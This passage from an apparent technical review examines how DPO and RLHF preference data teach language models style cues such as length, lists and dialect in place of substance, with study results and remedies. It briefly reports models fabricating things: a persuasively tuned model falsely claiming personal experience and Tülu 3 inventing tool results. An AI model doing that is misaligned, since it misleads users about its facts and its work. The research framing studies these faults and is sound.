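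Zang and colleagues also found that a reward model's sensitivity to style can affect what a language model learns. They chose ten reward models, five robust and five fragile, and used each one to train Llama-3-8B with PPO twice, once on normal data and once with restyled prompts and answers mixed in. GPT-5, instructed to ignore style, then compared the two models in each pair. The model trained with restyled data tended to do worse against its counterpart when the reward model was more fragile, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The experiment used only PPO, so it shows that this problem can occur in RLHF but not whether it is worse in DPO.

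Two studies of DPO-tuned models suggest that training on one answer can help with others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated answers hardly changed. Answers similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, which the paper calls semantic spillover. A style-invariant model should show this effect, but answers with similar meanings often share words, so token matching could produce some of it.

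*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates what DPO learns from chosen answers from what it learns from rejected ones. Late in training, learning from rejected answers helped shape the model's behaviour outside the training distribution, and the paper suggests this may help DPO generalise better than SFT. If so, the part of the loss that causes squeezing may also have benefits.

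None of these studies directly compares DPO and RLHF on robustness to changes of style. A direct comparison would tune two models from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs, one with DPO and the other with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model, then test both on prompts that differ only in wording.

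## The view that preference data teach style in place of substance

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so the model can learn any feature that regularly separates chosen answers from rejected ones. If the chosen answers are usually longer, more confident or more often laid out as lists, the model can lower its loss by favouring those features, whether or not the content is better. On this view, the choice of pairs matters more than the token-by-token scoring described in the previous section.

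Suppose training has produced an implicit reward that adds 0.5 for a correct answer and 1.5 for a list. A wrong answer in list form scores 1.5, and a correct answer in plain prose scores 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference of 1 means the wrong answer is preferred with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If both answers are lists, or both are prose, the correct one is preferred with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the reward does track correctness but gives layout more weight.

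### How a shortcut forms

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Core features, such as correctness, determine which answer is really better, while spurious features, such as length, only tend to accompany it. Write Δφ for the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and θ̃ for how far training has moved the weights. The DPO loss is then

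$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^{\top}\Delta\phi)\big]$$

At the start θ̃ is zero and all pairs have equal influence, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of its feature in Δφ. Suppose only the chosen answer is correct in 40% of pairs and only the rejected answer is correct in 10%. The average difference in correctness is then 0.3. If only the chosen answer is a list in 60% of pairs and only the rejected answer is a list in 10%, the average difference for lists is 0.5. The first step therefore increases the weight on lists by 5/3 as much as the weight on correctness.

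According to Moya and colleagues, style can gain weight because it predicts the winner directly, or because it correlates with a difference in substance and is credited with part of that difference's effect. Both depend on the kind of pairs in the dataset, so adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. If people judged only correctness, chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the network represented correctness perfectly, unlimited data would leave style with no weight, even if it correlated with correctness. In practice, judges reward style too, and a network can probably detect a list more easily than a subtle error.

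The converse also holds: whatever both answers share gives no signal. Suppose both begin with the same passage c and then continue differently, with o_w in the chosen answer and o_l in the rejected one. The log ratio of the chosen answer splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c,o_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c,o_w|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c|x)}+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w|x,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_w|x,c)}$$

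The log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers contain the same first part, so the subtraction in the loss removes it and its gradient, and only the continuations affect training.

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voice of a fictional character. The model wrote out a plan before each sentence. Zhu generated the rejected answers by running the SFT model without the list of the character's typical words, which made them faithful but bland. When the chosen and rejected answers had different plans, DPO ordered every training pair correctly by step 60, but the score for style with meaning preserved stayed at the SFT model's 0.610. The score rose to 0.632 when Zhu gave both answers the chosen answer's plan.

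That gain is small, and the test set had only 150 sentences, but only the shared plan changed in the comparison. The cancellation is exact only for a passage at the start of both answers, because the probability of later text depends on what comes before it. In variants of DPO that divide by answer length, the cancellation is also inexact when the two answers differ in length.

Zhu wanted the model to learn style, but to most developers a difference in style is noise. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a way to score preference pairs on that basis. It counts a difference as useful only if it concerns something the training is meant to teach, such as correctness or helpfulness, and the chosen answer is better in that respect. It counts differences in writing style, sarcasm or tone as irrelevant.

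### How far style separates the pairs

Chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in all four preference datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured in *From Lists to Emojis*. They were 20% longer when human users of a chatbot comparison site chose, 36% longer in a set of GPT-4 judgements from AlpacaEval, and 13% longer in UltraFeedback. The difference may be smaller in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 was instructed to rate truthfulness, honesty and other qualities separately before the scores were combined.

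Longer answers may also be better, so averages like these don't prove bias. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers with a particular feature, such as bold type, and removed only that feature, making 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three scorers favoured the version with the feature. An unbiased scorer would favour that version about 50% of the time.

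| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (explicit reward) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (DPO, implicit reward) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

GPT-4's preferences matter because developers have used it to label so much preference data. The DPO-tuned model favoured exclamation marks and links but penalised bold type, emojis and an affirmative tone, so it did not favour formatting in general. Zhang and colleagues trace its biases to its training data, UltraFeedback. This explanation fits the model's preference for links, which were more common in the chosen answers, but not its preference for exclamation marks, which were slightly more common in the rejected ones.

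Style separates the pairs much more sharply when every chosen answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove a simple formula for this case. If the model that writes the chosen answers uses a feature with frequency p_c and the other model uses it with frequency p_r, someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

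$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With bullet points in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, that is 75%, however large the dataset.

Curci and colleagues generated pairs using Qwen3 models with 32 and 0.6 billion parameters, with the models' reasoning switched off. The chosen answer was longer in 81% of these pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset, which used many models and a judge. Ettinger and colleagues used models of the same two sizes to build the pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model, but the 81% figure may not apply to those pairs because Curci and colleagues switched off reasoning.

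Formatting, as well as length, could distinguish chosen from rejected answers. One pair of Olmo 2 models wrote answers of nearly equal length to school maths problems, but a simple classifier could still tell chosen from rejected answers using 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs. It scored 0.83 for this pair and 1 for another pair of models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

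DPO worked poorly on datasets built from a single pair of models. When training started from the SFT version of Olmo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the original dataset raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Across the trained models, single-pair data gave about 27% higher accuracy at ordering the training pairs without a matching gain on benchmarks, as would be expected if the models had learned a shortcut.

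Curci and colleagues inferred the cause, since they did not remove the style features and retrain the models. They tested it indirectly by drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four models they trained, including from 0.8 to 2.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but fell slightly for the fourth. The gains remained well below those from the judged dataset.

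*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) emphasises substance instead, concluding that the quality of the chosen answers affects DPO's performance most and that the rejected answers matter less. The single-pair results suggest a limit to this, because good chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model did not prevent the poor outcome. Better answers may help only when the model can't lower the loss more easily by learning style.

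### From the pairs into the model

A small amount of biased data can greatly increase a reward model's preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold type or lists from a version of UltraFeedback, trained an explicit reward model on the rest, and then added pairs in which the formatted version won. Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold pairs raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

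They then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, used four of these reward models to pick the best and worst answers, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. All four tuned models used more bold type and lists than the original, which already used plenty. This happened even when the labels came from the reward model with no added biased pairs, so removing formatted answers from the data was not enough to prevent the increase.

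Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, examined which changes inside the network lower the loss. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features with rough labels such as "dashes" or "legal terminology". They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used UltraFeedback to train a small adapter that could only turn these features up or down. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model.

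The adapter raised the share of active features concerned with style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. It lowered the share concerned with honesty, safety and ethics by 44% and 54% respectively. The adapter had reduced the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When Ferrao and colleagues cancelled its changes to style features, the loss rose to 5.12, which undid more than half of the improvement. Cancelling its changes to the honesty, safety and ethics features raised the loss only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 when they cancelled the style changes and to 2.67 when they cancelled the others.

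This is good evidence that changing style is an easy way to satisfy the preferences in UltraFeedback. It is weaker evidence about normal DPO models, because the adapter badly damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. DPO uses a reference model to limit such drift, and full fine-tuning can change much more than the features of one layer.

### Varying style and correctness separately

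A test has to vary style and correctness independently to show which one a scorer relies on. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *RM-Bench*, and used it on explicit reward models and DPO-tuned models. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a right and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. That gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three.

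| Model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit reward) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B (implicit reward) | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (implicit reward) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

These figures are accuracy in per cent. Tulu-2-DPO loses 49 points when the elaborate style moves from the right answer to the wrong one, and scores below chance in the last column. The leading explicit reward model loses 42 points. SOLAR, by contrast, is more accurate when the wrong answer is the elaborate one, which suggests that its reward favours short, plain answers. DPO can therefore produce a strong style bias in either direction.

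### One preference set in three other voices

Most of this evidence concerns the style of answers, but a small study by two Stanford students also measured what happens when the questions change. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) applied SFT to the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, using chat examples. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, and separately on three versions of it in which another model had written the chosen answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive voice. The rejected answers were unchanged, so in these three versions the two answers in every pair differed in voice.

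They tested the models with HELM, a standard suite of benchmarks that includes a robustness score for questions asked in unexpected ways. Ordinary DPO reduced this score from 0.72 to 0.24, while the persuasive version raised it to 0.76. The score is the average share of the other five models that a model beats, so small differences in accuracy can change it a lot.

The table averages results from the paper's appendix for three of the five benchmarks (BoolQ, NaturalQuestions and QuAC). It omits the other two because their scores on ordinary and altered questions are identical. Scores are in per cent, and gaps were calculated before rounding.

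| Model | HELM robustness | Ordinary questions | Altered questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.72 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 16.1 |
| DPO, ordinary UltraFeedback | 0.24 | 50.7 | 30.6 | 20.1 |
| DPO, sycophantic | 0.56 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 22.0 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.48 | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.76 | 52.7 | 38.2 | 14.5 |

By the measure defined earlier, ordinary DPO widened the gap by 4 points and persuasive DPO narrowed it by 1.6. Most of the damage from ordinary DPO came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score on altered questions fell from 45% to 30%. The persuasive model scored less than 1 point above SFT on altered questions, and its answers had other problems. One answer about a piece of software included the false claim "I've done it countless times".

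The comparison between the DPO runs is unfair because their training differed. Ordinary DPO ran for two passes through the data with a beta of 0.1. The restyled runs used a beta of 0.0075 and stopped after 100 steps, about 3,200 pairs, because longer training produced degenerate text. The persuasive model may have stayed robust simply because it trained for less time. The study also used only one tiny model and one run per dataset, so it does little more than justify a larger experiment.

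### Remedies and what they fix

Length is the easiest feature to correct, because tokens are easy to count. The implicit reward adds up one log ratio per token, so if tuning raises every token's log probability by 0.01, a 400-token answer gains 4 and a 100-token answer gains 1, before multiplying by beta. Dividing each total by the answer's length gives 0.01 for both. A method called SamPO instead samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, then compares the two equal-sized sets.

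Another approach subtracts a penalty of α for each token from the objective that DPO starts from. The same algebra as before then gives a loss with one extra term, where |y| is the length of an answer:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)$$

If α is 0.002 and the chosen answer is 300 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.6. The pair's influence on the first training step then falls from 0.5 to 0.35, because length already explains part of the preference. If the chosen answer is instead 300 tokens shorter, the influence rises to 0.65.

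These corrections shorten answers. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which introduced SamPO, reports that length-normalised DPO produced answers averaging 250 tokens, against 400 for a version of DPO run in several rounds. The two methods had almost the same average benchmark scores, at 52.6 and 52.9.

Correcting for length leaves other differences in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text about 265 articles and then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The chosen answers were reference answers, and the rejected ones came from the model. About two thirds of the rejected answers had the facts right, so ordinary DPO was penalising correct knowledge for its phrasing.

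Their remedy uses a judge model to find the pairs in which both answers are factually right, then swaps the labels on those pairs. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each swapped pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). For example, if 100 out of 300 pairs have a factual difference, p is one third and the weight is one half. Those 100 pairs push the model towards the reference answers' style at full weight, and the 200 swapped pairs push it away at half weight. The effects on style cancel, leaving the effect of the factual differences. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same across pairs.

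Before preference tuning, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the articles correctly. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% at best, SamPO 57.3% and the style-debiased method 59.2%. SamPO also cut the answers to two words. Over three runs the style-debiased method averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over SamPO is uncertain. The benefit of style debiasing was much clearer on a test of facts that change over time, where ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8% and the style-debiased method raised it to 98.2%. Both tests measure knowledge without changing the style of the questions.

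Developers can also match the style of the two answers in each pair. If both have the same length, layout and tone, those features give no signal, for the same reason that Zhu's shared plans gave none. But matching can't remove a bias the model already has. To undo such a bias, Moya and colleagues recommend ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, with a winner picked at random.

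A tie changes the model only if the model already favours one of the styles. If m is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). For the reward at the start of this section, which gives lists a bonus of 1.5, tanh(m/2) is 0.64. The correction falls to zero once the model favours neither lists nor prose. Moya and colleagues found that choosing the ties with the largest predicted effect reduced reliance on spurious features as much as choosing ties at random, but required fewer ties. Their method assumes that developers can change an answer's style without changing its quality, which is easier for layout than for tone.

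Sometimes style goes along with the setting in which people made their choices. Users of an academic forum may write formally and also vote for formal answers, so formality looks like quality. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat the setting as a confounder, meaning something that influences both the text and the judgement. Their method inserts a description of a setting u into the prompt, calculates the DPO loss, repeats this for K settings and averages:

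$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x,u_k)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x,u_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x,u_k)}\right)$$

The settings were 18 Reddit communities for one dataset and, for another, the two instructions given to annotators, to look for helpfulness or for harmlessness. Le and colleagues report that the method beat ordinary DPO on both datasets. The method corrects only for recorded confounders, and theirs did not include length or layout. It also applies each recorded choice to every setting, although people made that choice in only one. The model could therefore still learn an academic forum's taste for formality and apply it everywhere.

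### Is the fault peculiar to DPO?

An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can learn the same shortcuts, so RLHF may be no better. RM-Bench supports this objection, since the accuracy of the leading explicit reward models also fell to around or below 50% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues also compared existing scorers from one model family, with one explicit and one implicit reward model for each of four preference datasets. The implicit model had the higher average accuracy for all four, by 2 to 5 points. These averages include comparisons where style helps as well as those where it hurts, so they don't show which kind is less biased, but they give no reason to single out DPO.

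The reference model seems to help. When Liu and colleagues left it out of the calculation, the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. This may be because a language model gives common, fluent phrasing a high probability whether or not it is correct, and dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of that effect.

Reinforcement learning can even make the bias worse. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold type and lists for ordinary DPO on a fixed set of answers, for DPO repeated on newly written answers, and for PPO. The last two are online methods, which keep generating answers and rewarding the ones the biased model scores highly. Both produced more of the favoured formatting than ordinary DPO did. A single round of online DPO with 20,000 prompts matched the bias of ordinary DPO with 60,000.

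RLHF gives developers a separate reward model that they can repair. Zhang and colleagues split theirs into two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and trained the quality output not to correlate with the amount of bold type or the number of list items. The reward model's preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in its accuracy on a standard test. Deleting every pair with such formatting removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Developers can also use the corrected reward model to label pairs for DPO.

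## The view that earlier training matters more, and the evidence from English dialects

Pretraining and SFT may largely determine how well a model handles an unfamiliar dialect before DPO starts, and DPO may do little to change that. If so, developers who want a robust model should look first at the data for the earlier stages. Most of the evidence comes from English dialects, because researchers can test the same model on several of them at each stage of training.

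### A guessing game in three kinds of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared released models of about 7 billion parameters before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning. They used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. In one American transcript, a player hints at Steve Jobs by describing a company boss on the level of Bill Gates who made popular phones with a bitten fruit as their symbol. Ryan and colleagues kept only games in which the guesser found the word, cut each transcript off just before the correct guess, and asked the model for the word.

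The base models did badly in all three dialects, with about 5% correct for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. SFT helped speakers of every dialect but helped Americans most. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for two SFT models built on Mistral.

| SFT model | US English | Indian English | Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +15.2 | +20.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +20.3 | +27.9 |

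Preference tuning changed accuracy far less, though it still favoured US English in one case. When DPO turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, accuracy on US English rose by a statistically significant amount. Using PPO to turn OpenChat into Starling did not significantly change accuracy in any dialect. Across all the models, the difference in accuracy between dialects grew from about 1 point before SFT to as much as 17.1 points at the end.

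The 1-point difference at the start is weak evidence that the base models handled the three dialects equally well. Accuracy of 5% to 8% leaves little room for a gap between dialects, so SFT may have exposed a gap that pretraining had created. The transcripts also come from different conversations, so some of the gap may reflect differences in what the players talked about. Ryan and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not test which part of the SFT data was responsible for the gap.

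Two other results in the same paper suggest that DPO and RLHF have limited influence. In the first, Tülu 2, whose SFT data was meant to be English but was about 13% other languages, improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse at answering questions in six of the nine. In the second result, the reward model used to train Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with a rank correlation of up to 0.93, but Starling's own rankings stayed close to those of the other Mistral models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward model has little influence on answers to questions that don't come up during preference tuning.

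### How DPO could pass a gap on

The closed-form solution behind DPO gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Take a right answer y and a wrong answer ȳ to the same prompt x. Dividing the ideal model's probability for one by its probability for the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi^{*}(\bar y|x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\bar y|x)}+\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)}{\beta}$$

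If the reward depends only on meaning, the last term is the same for a prompt in standard English and the same prompt in dialect. Any difference in log odds between the two versions then comes from the reference model, and ideal DPO does not change that difference.

The gap in accuracy can still change. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a 20% chance in standard English and a 10% chance in dialect, and the reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 in both. The chances become 40% and 23%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 17. If the model starts at 60% and 40% instead, it ends at 80% and 64%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. A change of a few points in the gap therefore doesn't prove that DPO treats the dialects differently.

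Real training can depart from this ideal. The network has to generalise from the prompts in its preference pairs, and if nearly all of those are in standard English, what it learns may carry over only partly to dialect. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### DiaLLM and the gap at each stage

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, ran the most detailed comparison of training stages. They continued pretraining Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on about 20 million tokens of English from 18 countries and regions. They then applied SFT, followed by either DPO or one of two online methods, GRPO and GSPO. In the online methods, the model writes four answers to each prompt and is rewarded for using dialect features while keeping the meaning close to that of a reference answer.

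Painter and colleagues tested the models on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on VALUE, a version of GLUE with its questions rewritten in African American English. The style gap is the GLUE score minus the VALUE score. Each targeted run used answers in one variety of English (Australian, Indian or Northern British) for both SFT and DPO. The gaps below are calculated from the published scores and given in percentage points.

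| Model | Variety targeted | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Effect of DPO on gap | Change in VALUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Australian | 5.65 | 11.08 | +5.43 | −5.94 |
| | Indian | 9.79 | 12.62 | +2.83 | −2.51 |
| | Northern British | 5.21 | 8.83 | +3.62 | −3.68 |
| Llama | Australian | 0.84 | 0.05 | −0.79 | +1.64 |
| | Indian | 5.95 | 7.11 | +1.16 | +1.02 |
| | Northern British | 8.38 | 5.42 | −2.96 | +2.68 |
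| Gemma | Australian | 2.10 | 5.98 | +3.88 | −3.18 |
| | Indian | 6.94 | 8.14 | +1.20 | −0.72 |
| | Northern British | 7.10 | 8.99 | +1.89 | −2.57 |

DPO widened the gap between GLUE and VALUE scores in seven of the nine runs. Qwen and Gemma got worse at African American English in every run, while Llama got better in every run. In Llama's Indian run, the gap widened only because the GLUE score rose more than the VALUE score. GRPO and GSPO always changed the gap by less than 1 point.

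The untargeted runs used ordinary UltraFeedback answers for SFT and pooled pairs from all three varieties for DPO. In these runs, the gap hardly changed after SFT.

| Model | Starting model | After more pretraining | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemma | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

Pretraining and SFT together narrowed the gap by between 2.9 and 13.9 points, while DPO moved it by at most 1.2. This is the best evidence for the view that earlier stages matter more. It is weaker evidence that the models became more robust, because most of the narrowing in Llama and Gemma came from worse scores on standard English. Gemma's GLUE score fell from 62.8 to 50.8 between the starting model and the end of SFT, and its VALUE score also fell, from 52.8 to 43.7. Only Qwen clearly improved on African American English, from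 56.1 to 65.6. It then scored higher on the dialect version than on the original, which suggests that something besides dialect contributes to the difference between the scores.

The choice of SFT data also had a large effect. In seven of the nine targeted runs, using dialect data instead of ordinary data for SFT changed the VALUE score more than the later DPO did. Qwen scored 7 to 13 points lower after dialect SFT than after ordinary SFT, while Gemma scored 5 to 7 points higher.

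Painter and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT determine performance on the benchmarks and that the last stage makes only a marginal difference. The results from the untargeted runs and the online methods fit this conclusion, but those from targeted DPO fit it less well, since Qwen lost almost 6 points on VALUE in one run.

### What the DiaLLM pairs taught

These results are weak evidence about ordinary DPO because the preference pairs were unusual. In each pair, the rejected answer was a standard English text and the chosen answer was the same text after a rule-based program rewrote it in dialect. Every pair therefore taught the model to prefer dialect, even in the untargeted runs. Most developers train on pairs where both answers are in more or less standard English.

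VALUE also tests a dialect that none of the pairs targeted. Painter and colleagues note that it is built around African American English, and recommend reading its scores as a sign of broad robustness to dialect. VALUE changes the dialect of the questions, while the pairs changed that of the answers. Qwen's result in the Australian run therefore means that training it to write Australian English made it worse at understanding African American English. The result can't show whether training on standard English answers would do the same.

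Training a model to write dialect can't fully explain the damage, since GRPO and GSPO also rewarded dialect and left the gap almost unchanged. But they used a different reward signal, which also included preserving the meaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

A separate benchmark, BESSTIE, does cover the three targeted varieties, but it tests only sentiment and sarcasm recognition. In the targeted runs, DPO raised some scores and lowered others, by at most 3.2 points for sentiment and 4.6 for sarcasm. BESSTIE has no matching standard English version, so it can't be used to measure a style gap.

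Small differences in any of these scores may not be meaningful. Painter and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so there is no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs. Most GLUE tasks also offer only two or three answers, and in the targeted runs Llama and Gemma mostly scored between 45% and 58%, not far above guessing. Llama's gap of 0.84 after Australian SFT, for example, partly reflects a GLUE score of only 46.

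### The dialect a model writes

Painter and colleagues also found that the last stage of training changed the dialect their models wrote more than it changed their benchmark scores. They gave the targeted models 25 casual prompts, such as a request for a good comfort meal after a rough day, and used a classifier to identify the variety of English in each answer. DPO raised the share of answers classified as Indian English from 52% to 76% for Qwen, from 48% to 64% for Llama and from 56% to 60% for Gemma. In the same runs, GLUE scores moved by at most 2.2 points and VALUE scores by at most 2.6. With only 25 prompts, each answer counts for 4 percentage points, so the gain for Gemma is a single answer.

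People who knew the varieties also compared answers from the Llama models, choosing the most dialectal of three answers, one each from DPO, GRPO and GSPO. They picked DPO 50% of the time for Indian English and 52% for Northern British English, compared with 33% expected by chance. Each variety had only two annotators, and the two for Indian English agreed in only 12% of trials.

By another measure, most of the gain in dialect use came from SFT. Painter and colleagues wrote a program to count specific dialect markers, such as "informations" or "I am understanding" in Indian English. In the Indian English runs, these markers were almost absent before SFT on dialect answers and increased sharply with it. DPO barely changed Qwen's average across the three varieties, which was 2.34 markers per thousand tokens after SFT and 2.32 after DPO. When GRPO was the last stage, it cut the figure to 0.87,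 even though it scored highest on the dialect reward it was optimising.

Without such training, models tend to write standard American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six tested models preferred standard American continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for instance, five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

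The data for every training stage is biased towards American English. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted matched American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the total in six pretraining datasets. For spelling and vocabulary together, the American share was 76% in SFT data and 80% in preference data. The higher figure for preference data doesn't prove that DPO makes a model's English more American, because it covers whole datasets rather than the differences between chosen and rejected answers.

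### Judging speakers by their dialect

Another test of style invariance is whether a model judges people differently because of their dialect. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave models a sentence such as "He says '...'. He is" and inserted a tweet in African American English or a standard English translation of it. They then measured how likely the model was to continue with each of a list of personality traits. For a trait t, with tweets x and their translations y, the association score is

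$$q(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\,|\,x_i)}{p(t\,|\,y_i)}$$

They averaged this over several sentence templates. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English.

Before any preference tuning, Llama 3 8B associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and more neutral ones with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues trained it with DPO and two other methods on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The pattern remained after each method, and also when they trained with DPO for three times as long or on different preference data.

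Barnhart and colleagues say that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. When they applied DPO directly to the base model, the trait scores rose by 0.175 on average, which means the probability ratio inside the logarithm rose by about 19%. When SFT came first, the average rise was only 0.053, or about 5%. With SFT first, the shifts in occupation scores also varied much less, although their average was no smaller.

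This suggests that SFT has more influence partly because it comes first. A study that always runs SFT before DPO can't show whether SFT is the more powerful method or has more influence only because it comes first. Barnhart and colleagues' experiment is limited by its use of LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Training the whole network might have changed the associations more.

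They also tried to fix the problem by running DPO on about 75,000 preference examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. This shifted the model's associations with the dialect, raising the trait scores by 0.157 on average, but the model still treated the dialect's speakers differently.

### Surface cues learned in SFT

SFT can also teach a model to react to a prompt's style in ways that nobody intended. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a Llama 3.1-based family of models with published training data. They searched for prompts that triggered inappropriate behaviour, then looked in the SFT data for features that tended to appear alongside that behaviour.

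Tülu 3 sometimes answered non-technical questions with code if they used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model had apparently learned to associate formal language with requests for code.

A similar accident made the model worse at maths. In one maths dataset, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. About 65% of that dataset's answers used a Python tool called SymPy, which Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and made up the results, and its accuracy fell.

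In another test, 1,500 logic questions were rewritten in the style of a dataset that asks for very short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens, often skipping its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, showed only a minor change on the same questions. This suggests that Tülu 3's training data caused the drop, because both models would have been affected if the rewriting had made the questions harder.

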